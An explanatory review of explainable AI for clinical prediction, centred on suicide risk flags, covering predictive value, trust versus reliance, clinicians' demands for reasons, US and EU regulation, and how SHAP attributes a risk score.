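# Explainable AI in High-Stakes Health Decisions: Clinician Trust, Clinician Behaviour and Suicide Risk

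## What does it mean for a medical AI to explain itself, and for a clinician to trust it?

Explainable AI is the set of methods and designs meant to help a person understand why an AI system gave a particular output. In medicine, the person is usually a doctor or nurse, and the output is a risk score, a measurement or a diagnosis. Many researchers want clinical AI systems to explain their outputs because they expect clinicians who can see why a system raised an alarm to act on it when it is justified and overrule it when it isn't. Experiments are needed to test whether clinicians do this, but the results are hard to interpret without first defining "explain" and "trust", which each have several meanings.

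### What a clinical prediction model does

A clinical prediction model takes in information about a patient and computes a score or a label. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, used a fairly typical one. It takes in 55 demographic details, laboratory results and vital signs from the hospital record, logged at various times since admission. It then computes the risk that the patient will die or move to intensive care within the next 24 hours. The team trained it on 284,302 admissions in Chicago. Other models start from an image. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, gave sonographers a model that takes an ultrasound picture of a fetal head and returns a two-week range for the age of the pregnancy.

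Models for suicide prevention also take in a health record and output a probability. If the probability passes a cut-off, the hospital's software may show a suicide risk flag, which is an alert in the patient's record that a model has estimated a raised risk of a suicide attempt.

Four numbers describe how well such a model performs. Sensitivity is the share of patients the model flags among those who go on to have the outcome. Specificity is the share it leaves unflagged among those who don't. Both depend on the cut-off, so researchers also report the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which covers every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who didn't; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Positive predictive value, the number that matters most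 to a clinician looking at a flag, is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome.

Even when a model is decent, only a small share of the patients it flags may go on to have the predicted outcome. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 53 studies, including Bentley's 2025 study of 812,114 American patients assessed for suicide risk. The model in that study had a sensitivity of 69.7% and a specificity of 86.9% for self-harm within 180 days, which occurred in about 0.4% of the patients. Among 100,000 such patients, about 400 would self-harm in that period, and the model would flag about 279 of them. It would also wrongly flag 13.1% of the other 99,600, or roughly 13,000 people. Of the roughly 13,300 patients flagged, about 2% would self-harm within 180 days.

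A model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, depends on how common the outcome is. Spittal and colleagues considered a hypothetical model in which people who have the outcome are ten times as likely to be flagged as people who don't. Its positive predictive value would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population, but 66% for repeat self-harm among patients just discharged after self-harm. They also warn that studies comparing equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome set the prevalence at 50%, which makes the model look better than it would in practice.

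### Readable models, black boxes and the explanations attached to them

A directly interpretable model, such as a short regression formula or a points score, is simple enough to read without a separate explanation. For example, a points score for suicide risk might give two points for a previous attempt and one for a recent discharge from a psychiatric hospital, and a clinician could check the total by hand. In a black-box model, the steps from input to output are too complex for a person to follow. Brown and colleagues include neural networks, gradient-boosted trees and random forests among the types that clinicians find hard to interpret, and all three are in clinical use.

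The usual remedy for a black box is a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the model's output after the model has produced it. Because the method is separate from the model, its explanation can be accurate or misleading whether or not the prediction is correct.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example by ranking the inputs that matter most across all patients, while a local explanation covers one output for one patient. A recent hospital discharge might rank low in the model overall but still account for most of one patient's score. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a mixed systematic review, reports that health professionals are more interested in local explanations.

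The common kinds of explanation look like this on the screen:

| Kind | What the clinician sees | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SHAP is the common method) | A share of the credit for the output, input by input | Breathing rate raised this patient's risk score most |
| Heatmap, or saliency map | An overlay marking the image areas that most influenced the output | A bright patch over one part of a scan |
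| Similar cases | Earlier cases that resemble this one | This scan looks like that of a known 30-week fetus |
| Counterfactual | A change to the input that would have changed the output | With a lower heart rate, the patient would have fallen below the alert line |
| Rule | Conditions sufficient for the output | If heart rate and lactate both exceed set values, the alert stands |
| Written reasons | Sentences giving grounds for the output | A paragraph from a language model |

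Each of these explanations leaves something out. Nicolson and colleagues point out that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model was sensitive to, but not what it detected there. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the lung still has to guess whether the model responded to a shadow, an edge or a scanning artefact.

A convincing explanation that misdescribes the model can be worse than an incomplete one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to the reader. They give the example of a text generator added to a model and trained on explanations written by people. It will produce sentences that people find reasonable, but nothing in its training ties them to the model's computation. They suggest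 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction of reoffending.

Suppose a hospital model raises a patient's risk score mainly because somebody ordered a blood test at three in the morning, but the explanation lists breathing rate and heart rate. A doctor would find that explanation plausible and come away with a false idea of what the score reflects. She would then have no reason to doubt the score when a test ordered for some trivial reason raises it.

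Her approval would show that the explanation was plausible, but not whether it was faithful. Plausibility depends on the reader's knowledge and biases, and user studies can measure it, according to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022). User studies are not suitable for testing faithfulness, which requires examining the model. Nobody can observe a complex model's decision process directly, so tests of faithfulness rely on proxies. Different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

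### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

In this field, trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation, whereas reliance is how far the system's advice changes a person's decision. Lee and See (2004) argued in *Trust in automation* that trust guides how people rely on a machine when it is too complex to understand fully. This describes a clinician using a black-box model fairly well.

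Trust influences whether a doctor follows a system's advice, but it doesn't settle the matter. A doctor may follow a system she distrusts because the ward is full and there is no time to check. She may also trust a system because it tends to agree with her, without ever having examined its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that trust ratings can't be used to tell whether people rely on the advice appropriately.

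The two also need different measurements. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I trust the algorithm". For reliance they watch decisions. They may count how often the final decision matches the AI's, or how often people switch after seeing its advice. When the decision is a number, such as a dose or an age, they can use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from a person's first estimate to the AI's estimate that the final estimate covers:

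weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates a pregnancy at 200 days. The AI estimates 220 days, and after seeing this she settles on 215. She has moved 15 of the 20 days towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the AI's. A negative weight means moving away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means overshooting it. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave one AI adviser an average weight of 0.38.

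The formula is undefined when the person and the AI initially agree, because the denominator is then zero, and it gives extreme values when they start out close. Nicolson and colleagues dropped such cases from their calculation. They also observe that many authors call the weight of advice a measure of trust. For example, *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) has trust in its title and the weight of advice among its measures. A reader who doesn't check the method could easily mistake a finding about behaviour for one about attitude.

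The formula also doesn't include the true gestational age, so the sonographer's weight of advice is 0.75 whether her revised estimate is more accurate or less. She has cut her error from 18 days to 3 if the pregnancy is really at 218 days, but raised it from 2 days to 13 if it is at 202.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and not following it when it is worse. In the 218-day pregnancy, the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the sonographer's first estimate, so moving towards it was appropriate. In the 202-day pregnancy, her first estimate was closer, so moving towards the AI's was over-reliance, which means following advice that is worse than one's own judgement. Under-reliance means not following advice that is better.

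### Accepting more advice and deciding better

For yes-or-no decisions, counting cases shows how following advice differs from being right. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the AI is right in 80. Without explanations, a clinician accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so the 12 wrong answers she rejects also count as correct decisions, giving 60 + 12 = 72. She is then given one of two explanations, A or B.

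| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 8 | 68 | 72 |
| Explanation A | 70 | 16 | 86 | 74 |
| Explanation B | 70 | 4 | 74 | 86 |

Explanation A made the clinician much worse at telling good advice from bad, although it raised her acceptance of the AI's answers from 68% to 86% and her accuracy from 72% to 74%. Without an explanation, she accepted 75% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones; with A, she accepted 87.5% and 80%. She would have averaged the same 74% accuracy by accepting nine in ten answers at random, and would have reached 80% by accepting them all. The clinician and the AI together were more accurate than the AI alone only with explanation B.

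Schoeffer and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, analyse the same problem formally. When people can't tell right advice from wrong and the AI is right more often than not, following it more often raises their expected accuracy without making them any better at judging its advice. Two interventions can also raise accuracy by the same amount even though one makes people follow the AI more and the other makes them follow it less.

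An acceptance rate doesn't determine accuracy either. The clinician who accepts 68 answers could be correct in 48 to 88 cases, depending on which 68 they are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a wider range. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

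The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) produced a pattern somewhat like explanation A's, but with smaller effects. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether participants followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. The experiment found no sign that explanations improved discernment, though it can't exclude a small improvement.

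Some of the answers the clinician "accepted" in the 100-case count were ones she would have given anyway. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. A cleaner method is to record a first decision, show the advice, record the final decision and look only at cases where the first decision and the advice differed. Researchers can then measure how often people switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong. Raees and Papangelis found that about half of the experiments in their review measured reliance this way. They also found that 20 of the 22 used lay people, which limits what the results can show about doctors.

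### What different studies can show

Researchers who do recruit clinicians mostly use one of three designs. In a vignette study, clinicians read a written case, see some AI advice and say what they would do. The researchers control everything, including when the advice is wrong, so they can isolate the effect of an explanation cheaply and with many participants. But they measure only what clinicians say they would do for a fictional patient.

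In a reader study, clinicians interpret real images or records, typically with and without the AI. The researchers already know the correct answers, so they can score accuracy. However, the cases are still a selection, and the clinicians' answers don't affect anyone's treatment. Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound study had ten clinicians, and they acknowledge that it captured only immediate reactions. Someone who had used the tool for a year might behave differently.

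A clinical trial randomly assigns patients, clinicians or wards to different kinds of care and tracks the outcomes. It is the only one of these designs that can show whether patients fare better. But a trial that compares an explained AI with no AI can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. Separating them requires a third group that gets the same predictions without explanations. Suicide attempts are also rare, so a trial needs a great many patients to detect a difference in them.

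Most of the evidence comes from surveys and simulations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Of these, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated laboratory settings, and only 2 took place in real clinical environments. In 12 studies, researchers simulated the AI and scripted its advice. Researchers measured performance in 33 studies, attitudes in 20, and actions such as accepting or rejecting advice in 18. Only 5 studies measured all three, so very few can show whether a change in trust changes what clinicians do and, in turn, whether their decisions are correct.

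## Why is an explanation thought essential when the decision concerns suicide?

A clinician who sees a suicide risk flag has to decide how to respond, with options ranging from asking a question to arranging a hospital admission against the patient's will. The patient may have come in for something else and may say that nothing is wrong. Many clinicians and researchers hold that the clinician therefore needs the model's reasons as well as its score. They argue that reasons would show her what to act on, expose the model's errors, let her justify her decision to the patient, and make her willing to use the tool, but the evidence for these four claims is uneven.

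### What follows a flag

A flag can help a patient only if someone responds to it. In the mildest response, the clinician asks the patient about suicidal thoughts, perhaps using a standard questionnaire. They may then write a safety plan together, a short list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact in a crisis. Stronger responses include referring the patient to a specialist, calling the family and sending the patient to the emergency department. Many legal systems allow a hospital to detain a patient who refuses help if the clinician thinks the danger is immediate.

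Which of these happens depends largely on the setting. For *Designing a Clinical Decision Support Tool That Leverages Machine Learning*, Haroz, Grubin and colleagues (2021) interviewed nine case managers and supervisors who follow up reports of suicidal behaviour on the White Mountain Apache and Navajo reservations. For someone at long-term risk, they would arrange regular wellness checks and help getting counselling. For someone in urgent danger, they might drive the person to a counsellor or, if necessary, call the police to take the person to an emergency department.

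*Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, by Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues, reports on ten focus groups with 40 providers at Massachusetts General Hospital in early 2020. Participants in nine groups described sending high-risk patients for emergency evaluation or admission, while participants in only two mentioned a safety plan or another brief treatment for suicide risk. Legal liability was the most common concern about the prediction models and came up in all ten groups. Participants feared that a court would hold them responsible if they sent a flagged patient home and the patient later attempted suicide. Participants in six groups expected flags to send more people to emergency departments and inpatient beds that were already full.

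A flag can therefore push a clinician towards admission even when she doubts it, and she will often have grounds for doubt, because about 2% of patients flagged by the model described earlier would go on to self-harm within 180 days. Clinicians do say they would tolerate false alarms. *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention* (Brown, Benhamou and colleagues, 2020, a separate team from the Brown group in Chicago) reports a survey in which 87% of mental health clinicians thought missing a high-risk patient worse than flagging one who was not at risk. Of those, 56% called it at least five times worse.

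But a ratio of five to one is far too low to justify a predictive value of 2%. For every 100 patients flagged, such a model is right about two and wrong about 98, so a missed patient would have to count as 49 times worse than a false alarm for the two to balance. The survey's scale stopped at "5 times or more", so nobody knows how many respondents would accept a ratio that high. The right ratio also depends on what the clinician does next. An unnecessary admission is much worse for a patient than an unnecessary conversation, and a flag without an explanation doesn't help the clinician choose between them.

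### What clinicians ask to see

Brown and colleagues' survey is the usual evidence that clinicians want explanations in this setting. The team recruited 139 people through professional mailing lists and social media between October 2018 and April 2019. Eleven gave only their consent and another 60 stopped after the questions about themselves, which left 68 with complete data. Most of those 68 were social workers, psychologists and counsellors. All four psychiatrists who started the survey dropped out.

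Of the 68 respondents, 94% said they would like to know which features had led to a patient's flag, and 88% said that knowing them would influence treatment. But they answered without an actual flag or patient in front of them. The survey measured what respondents wanted and how they expected to behave, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may differ from what an observer would see. It also had no comparison group that imagined a flag without reasons, so it can't show that reasons change what clinicians do.

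Participants in all ten Boston focus groups also said they wanted to see the features behind an individual patient's score, the most frequent recommendation in the discussions. The researchers had shown them a prototype screen that listed the patient's top risk factors, which may have prompted some of the interest. Participants in nine groups wanted to see how a patient's score had changed over time, and those in six wanted the tool to separate lasting risk factors from ones that vary.

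The case managers on the reservations wanted a simple result, which might make them look like an exception. Even when the interviewer asked about low, medium and high risk, they talked only about high and low. Haroz and colleagues therefore turned the model's probability into a yes-or-no flag. They set the cut-off to favour specificity, so that the flag would rarely pick out people who were clearly not at risk, and relied on the case managers' judgement to catch people it missed.

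The case managers also wanted reasons. Some of those who doubted the flag's usefulness suggested that it come with as much information as possible, so that they could compare the model's factors with what they knew about the person. They also wanted to know exactly how the model calculated a score. The team couldn't provide this because of limits in the data platform and the time needed to process each person's information. The model applied simple formulas to answers on a follow-up form, but this simplicity didn't help the case managers much if the screen showed them only "high" or "low".

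### Reasons as a guide to treatment

The most practical argument for explanations is that a clinician who knows what raised a patient's estimated risk may know where to start treatment, whereas the probability alone gives her nothing to treat. A flag that reflects a recent worsening of depression seems to call for a different response from one that reflects heavy drinking. Participants in the Boston groups suggested that seeing the features could guide their next steps. When Brown and colleagues asked respondents which items of information from a flag would change their course of action, 94% chose increased thoughts of suicide, while 31% chose heart conditions and 25% middle age.

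The main objection is that a feature can predict an outcome without causing it. Suppose that patients who miss appointments are more likely to attempt suicide, because people tend to stop coming as their depression deepens. A model trained on their records will use missed appointments to predict attempts, and a feature attribution may rank missed appointments as the most important feature. The clinic could send reminders, and attendance might improve, but the patients would be just as depressed as before. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model and still lead the clinician to address the wrong problem.

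Many of the predictors in real suicide models are even less useful as targets for treatment. Brown and colleagues describe a US Army model that used 421 features and a Veterans Administration model that used 381. Male sex and young age were among the predictors, and no treatment changes either. Other features had no obvious connection with suicide, or mattered only in combination. A diagnosis might add almost nothing to one patient's score and a lot to another's, depending on what else is in the record. A short list of separate factors can therefore mislead even a clinician who knows that prediction isn't causation.

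Brown and colleagues conclude that clinicians should use the features to understand why the model classed a patient as high-risk, and then treat the mechanisms of suicide risk that research has identified, such as hopelessness and a lack of social connection. Although their participants overwhelmingly asked to see the features, Bentley and colleagues similarly warn that displaying them may lead a clinician to assume that dealing with a listed factor will lower the patient's risk.

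This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. A predictor that isn't a cause can still give a clinician something useful to ask about. In the example of the missed appointments, a clinician who asks the patient why he stopped coming may learn about the depression, whereas one who only sends reminders won't. Reasons are more useful as prompts for questions than as a list of things to fix. Brown and colleagues left it to future research to determine whether using them that way leads to better care.

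### Reasons as a check on the model

A clinician often has information that the model lacks. She may know that a diagnosis in the record was a mistake, or that a crisis listed as recent ended two years ago. If the explanation shows that the flag depends on that entry, she can discount the flag. Participants in six of the Boston groups worried about the quality of the data in health records, and an explanation gives them at least some chance of noticing when bad data has affected a flag.

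*Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers* (Dayal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 providers at Johns Hopkins Medicine and the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore, and interviewed eight providers, nine young patients and one caregiver. The young patients, who were about 23 on average, thought a model would often get imminent risk wrong because the events that matter most in someone's life may never reach the medical record. An explanation can show a clinician what the model used, so she can ask about what it left out.

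A wrong entry is easier to spot than a wrong model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 publications, discusses a well-known case in which a model learned that asthma protected patients with pneumonia. Patients with asthma had done better because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If the model can be inspected, anyone who knows medicine can see that it would be dangerous to use this pattern to decide who needs care. A counterargument in the review is that the data were at fault, since a model with full information about treatment would have learned that asthma was dangerous without intensive care. Either way, developers should find this sort of mistake before a hospital installs the model, because a doctor with one patient and a list of five factors is much less likely to find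 it.

Blackman and Veerapen are sceptical of the argument from error more generally. They point out that developers can test a black-box model on patients outside its training data, and that a hospital can compare its own patients with those in the training data. Neither check requires an explanation of any single output. They also cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. One writer they quote adds that if the explanation can also be wrong, the system has another way to fail.

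A further difficulty in suicide prevention is that a surprising reason may be a good one. Clinicians learn to look for suicidal thoughts, plans and previous attempts. A model is useful mainly because it may find patients whom this approach misses, which requires other information. Suppose two patients have the same predicted risk, but the explanation lists increased thoughts of suicide for one and middle age and heart disease for the other. The survey suggests that nearly every clinician would change their plans for the first patient, but fewer than a third would do so for the second based on either factor alone. If the model is right about both, the explanation has led clinicians to neglect a patient at equal risk.

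Brown and colleagues regard this as a serious problem. They expect clinicians to follow a model only when its reasons look sensible, which they say "defeats the purpose of the algorithm altogether." Checking an explanation can help a clinician reject a bad flag, but it can also lead her to reject a good one. Which happens more often depends on how well her idea of a sensible reason matches the patterns that hold in the data, and a survey of preferences can't measure that.

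### What a clinician can tell the patient

The third argument concerns what the patient needs to know. A person who learns that a computer has marked her as a suicide risk can reasonably ask why, and a clinician who can say only that the software produced a high number will struggle to answer. If the clinician proposes treatment, the patient needs to understand enough to agree or refuse. The case for giving reasons is even stronger if the clinician overrides a refusal.

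Blackman and Veerapen don't think informed consent requires an explainable model. They note that doctors routinely treat illnesses whose cause they don't know and prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and that patients can still consent because they know the likely benefits and harms. In their view, a doctor who combines an unexplained AI output with other evidence can still explain her own reasoning, and a doctor with no other evidence couldn't assess an explanation anyway. They think critics often confuse using a black box with letting it decide.

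Their argument works quite well for what usually happens after a flag. The clinician talks to the patient, and if the patient describes suicidal thoughts, the clinician has her own reason for a safety plan or an admission. She no longer needs the model's reasons, because the flag only prompted her to ask.

An explanation would be most useful when the model flags a patient who denies suicidal thoughts. Bentley and colleagues cite research in which up to three-quarters of people who died by suicide had denied such thoughts at their last health care visit. Participants in their own study were particularly interested in using a model to find patients whom ordinary screening misses, and many of those patients will say that they are fine. The clinician can't easily tell whether such a patient is concealing something or the model is wrong, which it usually will be at a 2% predictive value. She should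 also be most reluctant to use force in these cases, because a list of statistical predictors is not evidence that this particular person is in danger today.

The young people and the caregiver in Dayal and colleagues' interviews wanted to know how the hospital would collect, store and use their data, whether companies could buy it, and whether they could say no. Providers suggested letting patients opt out of the model altogether. These are demands for openness about the system rather than for a list of features. A hospital could meet them with a black-box model, and even a fully readable model would not be enough to meet them on its own.

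They also cared about how the conversation was handled. One participant said that a doctor who spent a whole visit talking about depression when the patient had come in with a twisted ankle would seem not to be listening. Several thought that pressing people to talk before they were ready could put them off health care. The providers who worked with adolescents worried about coercive care and about parents learning of a risk status that the patient wanted to keep private. An explanation could make that last problem worse, since a list of contributing factors might reveal a diagnosis or a history of drug use that the parent didn't know about. Bentley and colleagues' participants disagreed about whether patients should see what the tool displays, with people in six groups in favour and people in six against.

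An explanation could also reduce or increase a doctor's liability. If she disagrees with a flag, knowing what it depended on makes it easier to record why, and that record gives her something to show a court. But a stated reason that she ignored could count against her. Dayal and colleagues' interviewees worried about being responsible for patients who were flagged but never turned up for their visit, and explaining the score would not solve that problem.

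### Getting clinicians to use the tool

A model can't help anyone if clinicians ignore it, and Brown and colleagues suggest that clinicians may ignore flags that come without reasons. Some of the case managers on the reservations thought that reasons would help them trust the flag and explain it to the other community organisations they work with. This is plausible as a claim about attitudes, but all the evidence for it in suicide prevention comes from people imagining a tool. The case managers, for example, had never used the model that the team was designing for them.

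Clinicians also say that things other than reasons would help them accept a model. In eight of the ten Boston groups, participants said that a model should be shown to be accurate or to outperform clinical judgement before a hospital adopts it. Participants in eight groups also wanted standard procedures for responding to a flag. In the Baltimore survey, 49% of providers had ethical concerns about predicting suicide risk, and the interviewees insisted that a hospital should have enough mental health care to offer flagged patients before it switches on a model. A hospital could meet all of these conditions without explaining the model's scores. Blackman and Veerapen argue more generally that clinicians can base their trust on evidence that a tool is accurate and reliable.

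Even if explanations make clinicians more willing to act on flags, patients benefit only if the clinicians respond well. Brown and colleagues asked respondents what they would do after receiving a flag with information about why it had appeared. The most common answer, given by 91%, was a safety plan or crisis response plan, both of which research has linked to less suicidal behaviour. But 21% said they would complete a no-suicide contract, in which a patient promises not to attempt suicide.

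Brown and colleagues call the finding that some respondents chose these contracts "alarming". They report that research has found no evidence that the contracts work and, at worst, has linked them to more self-harm. That link comes from psychiatric inpatient wards and may partly reflect staff asking for promises from the patients they were most worried about, so it doesn't prove that the contracts cause harm. Still, a signed promise can reassure a clinician without making the patient any safer. The respondents who chose a contract did so on the assumption that the flag came with an explanation. They needed training in what to do next, which an explanation of the flag doesn't provide.

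### The same request in HIV care

Clinicians also ask for reasons in sensitive fields other than suicide prevention, such as HIV care. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a prototype to 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists, social workers and case managers. The tool was meant to display a patient's risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer keeps the virus under control, along with a feature attribution from a post hoc method called LIME. Because the prototype was a fixed mock-up with three invented cases, the study shows how clinicians reacted to the design but can't show whether it improved their decisions.

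The participants gave two reasons for wanting explanations that clinicians in suicide prevention also give. They wanted to know what to act on, and they wanted to check the model against their own judgement. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would fix that first. Another participant would look at the explanation mainly when the AI's risk level differed from their own, and otherwise wouldn't bother to click on it. This participant also had little interest in the exact weight of each factor. They wanted an explanation to be available when they disagreed with the model, which is a more modest request than an explanation with every output.

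The causal argument is stronger in HIV care. Treatment works only if the patient takes the drugs, so it is clear how losing housing, insurance or transport can lead to viral failure. A clinic that arranges transport removes a real obstacle. Even so, the explanation could be a poor guide to what to fix, because participants regarded housing and income as crucial and the model had no data on several of these social factors. A feature attribution can only assign credit to the model's inputs, so it may highlight a missed visit when the patient's real problem is eviction.

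HIV clinicians can also measure a patient's viral load directly, and one participant said that looking at it made a separate risk score unnecessary. No blood test shows whether someone is about to attempt suicide. The clinician has to rely on what the patient tells her, her own impression and the record, and she may have to decide the same day whether to let the patient leave. Wu and colleagues' participants also worried about clinical responsibility, but they imagined responding to a high score with offers of help, such as asking a social worker to look for housing. Clinicians in both fields want reasons for a score, but those in suicide prevention have less to check the model against and more power over the patient if they believe it.

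### What the law requires in the United States

American law has no general rule that a medical AI must explain itself. It makes reviewability a condition for escaping regulation. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions doesn't count as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore doesn't regulate it as one. The software must meet four conditions:

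- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from certain instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

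The fourth condition resembles the theory behind explainable AI. Congress assumed that a professional who can examine the grounds for a recommendation will use her own judgement. But the condition only requires the software to let her examine them, so a company can meet it even if no doctor ever reads the grounds. Failing the condition doesn't make software illegal. The FDA may regulate it as a device, and a manufacturer can then market a black-box model if it meets the safety and effectiveness requirements for devices.

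The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. To make independent review possible, it recommends that developers describe the software's purpose and intended patients, summarise in plain language how the algorithm works, describe the data and the validation results, and show the patient-specific information behind a recommendation, including what is missing. Much of this information describes the system as a whole, and a feature attribution alone wouldn't cover it. The FDA also reasons that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for such decisions doesn't meet the fourth condition.

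Whether a suicide flag is exempt depends on its design. The 2022 guidance placed software that gives a risk score for a specific condition outside the exemption. The 2026 revision is less strict about software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions. A tool that suggests a routine follow-up and shows the basis for that suggestion would have a better case for exemption than one that tells an emergency doctor whom to detain.

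### What the law requires in the European Union

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to make them transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information that helps to explain its output. The article doesn't prescribe feature attribution or any other technique, and "where applicable" leaves providers some discretion.

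Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The drafters evidently didn't assume that a person who can interpret an output will also resist it when it is wrong.

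Article 86 comes closest to giving patients a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Admitting a patient against her will would presumably be significant enough. If she asked, the hospital would have to explain how it reached its decision, but it wouldn't have to break down the model's score.

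Whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers a suicide model depends on why the Act classes the model as high-risk. The article applies to systems listed in Annex III, which sets out sensitive uses of AI. Medical devices that need assessment by an outside body generally become high-risk by another route, through Article 6(1) and the product laws listed in Annex I. A model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is therefore outside Article 86. But Annex III includes systems for triaging patients in emergency health care, so a model that ranks people in an emergency department by suicide risk might be covered, while a similar model in a psychiatric clinic might not.

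Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to these systems. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

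## How are the explanations produced, and are they true to the model?

Neither American nor European law prescribes a technique for explaining a model, and in medicine most developers choose from a short list. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) lists SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM as the most common choices, all of which are post hoc methods. Each calculates a specific property of the model, which is narrower than what a clinician usually means by a reason. Some popular heatmaps also hardly change in tests that scramble the model they are supposed to explain.

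### How SHAP divides up a risk score

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. Here, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's score and a baseline, normally the model's average prediction.

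Suppose a suicide risk model has only two inputs, a previous attempt and a recent discharge from a psychiatric hospital. It predicts a risk of 1% for a patient with neither, 4% for a previous attempt alone, 2% for a recent discharge alone and 9% for both. With 1% as the baseline, a patient with both is 8 points above it, and SHAP divides those 8 points between the two inputs.

How much each factor adds depends on which one the calculation adds first:

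| Order | Previous attempt adds | Recent discharge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt first | 3 points (from 1% to 4%) | 5 points (from 4% to 9%) |
| Discharge first | 7 points (from 2% to 9%) | 1 point (from 1% to 2%) |
| Average | 5 points | 3 points |

SHAP takes the average, so the previous attempt gets 5 points and the recent discharge gets 3, which together make up the 8-point rise. For a model with n inputs, the share φᵢ of input i is:

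φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

S is any set of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. f(S) is the model's score given only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is how much the score changes when input i is added to S. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this proportion is always one half, so the table uses a simple average.

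Lundberg and Lee show that only this way of dividing up a prediction has all three of the following properties. The baseline and the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets no share, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. This result gives SHAP a firmer mathematical basis than most of its rivals, but it shows only that the division is fair in a particular sense, not whether clinicians need a fair division.

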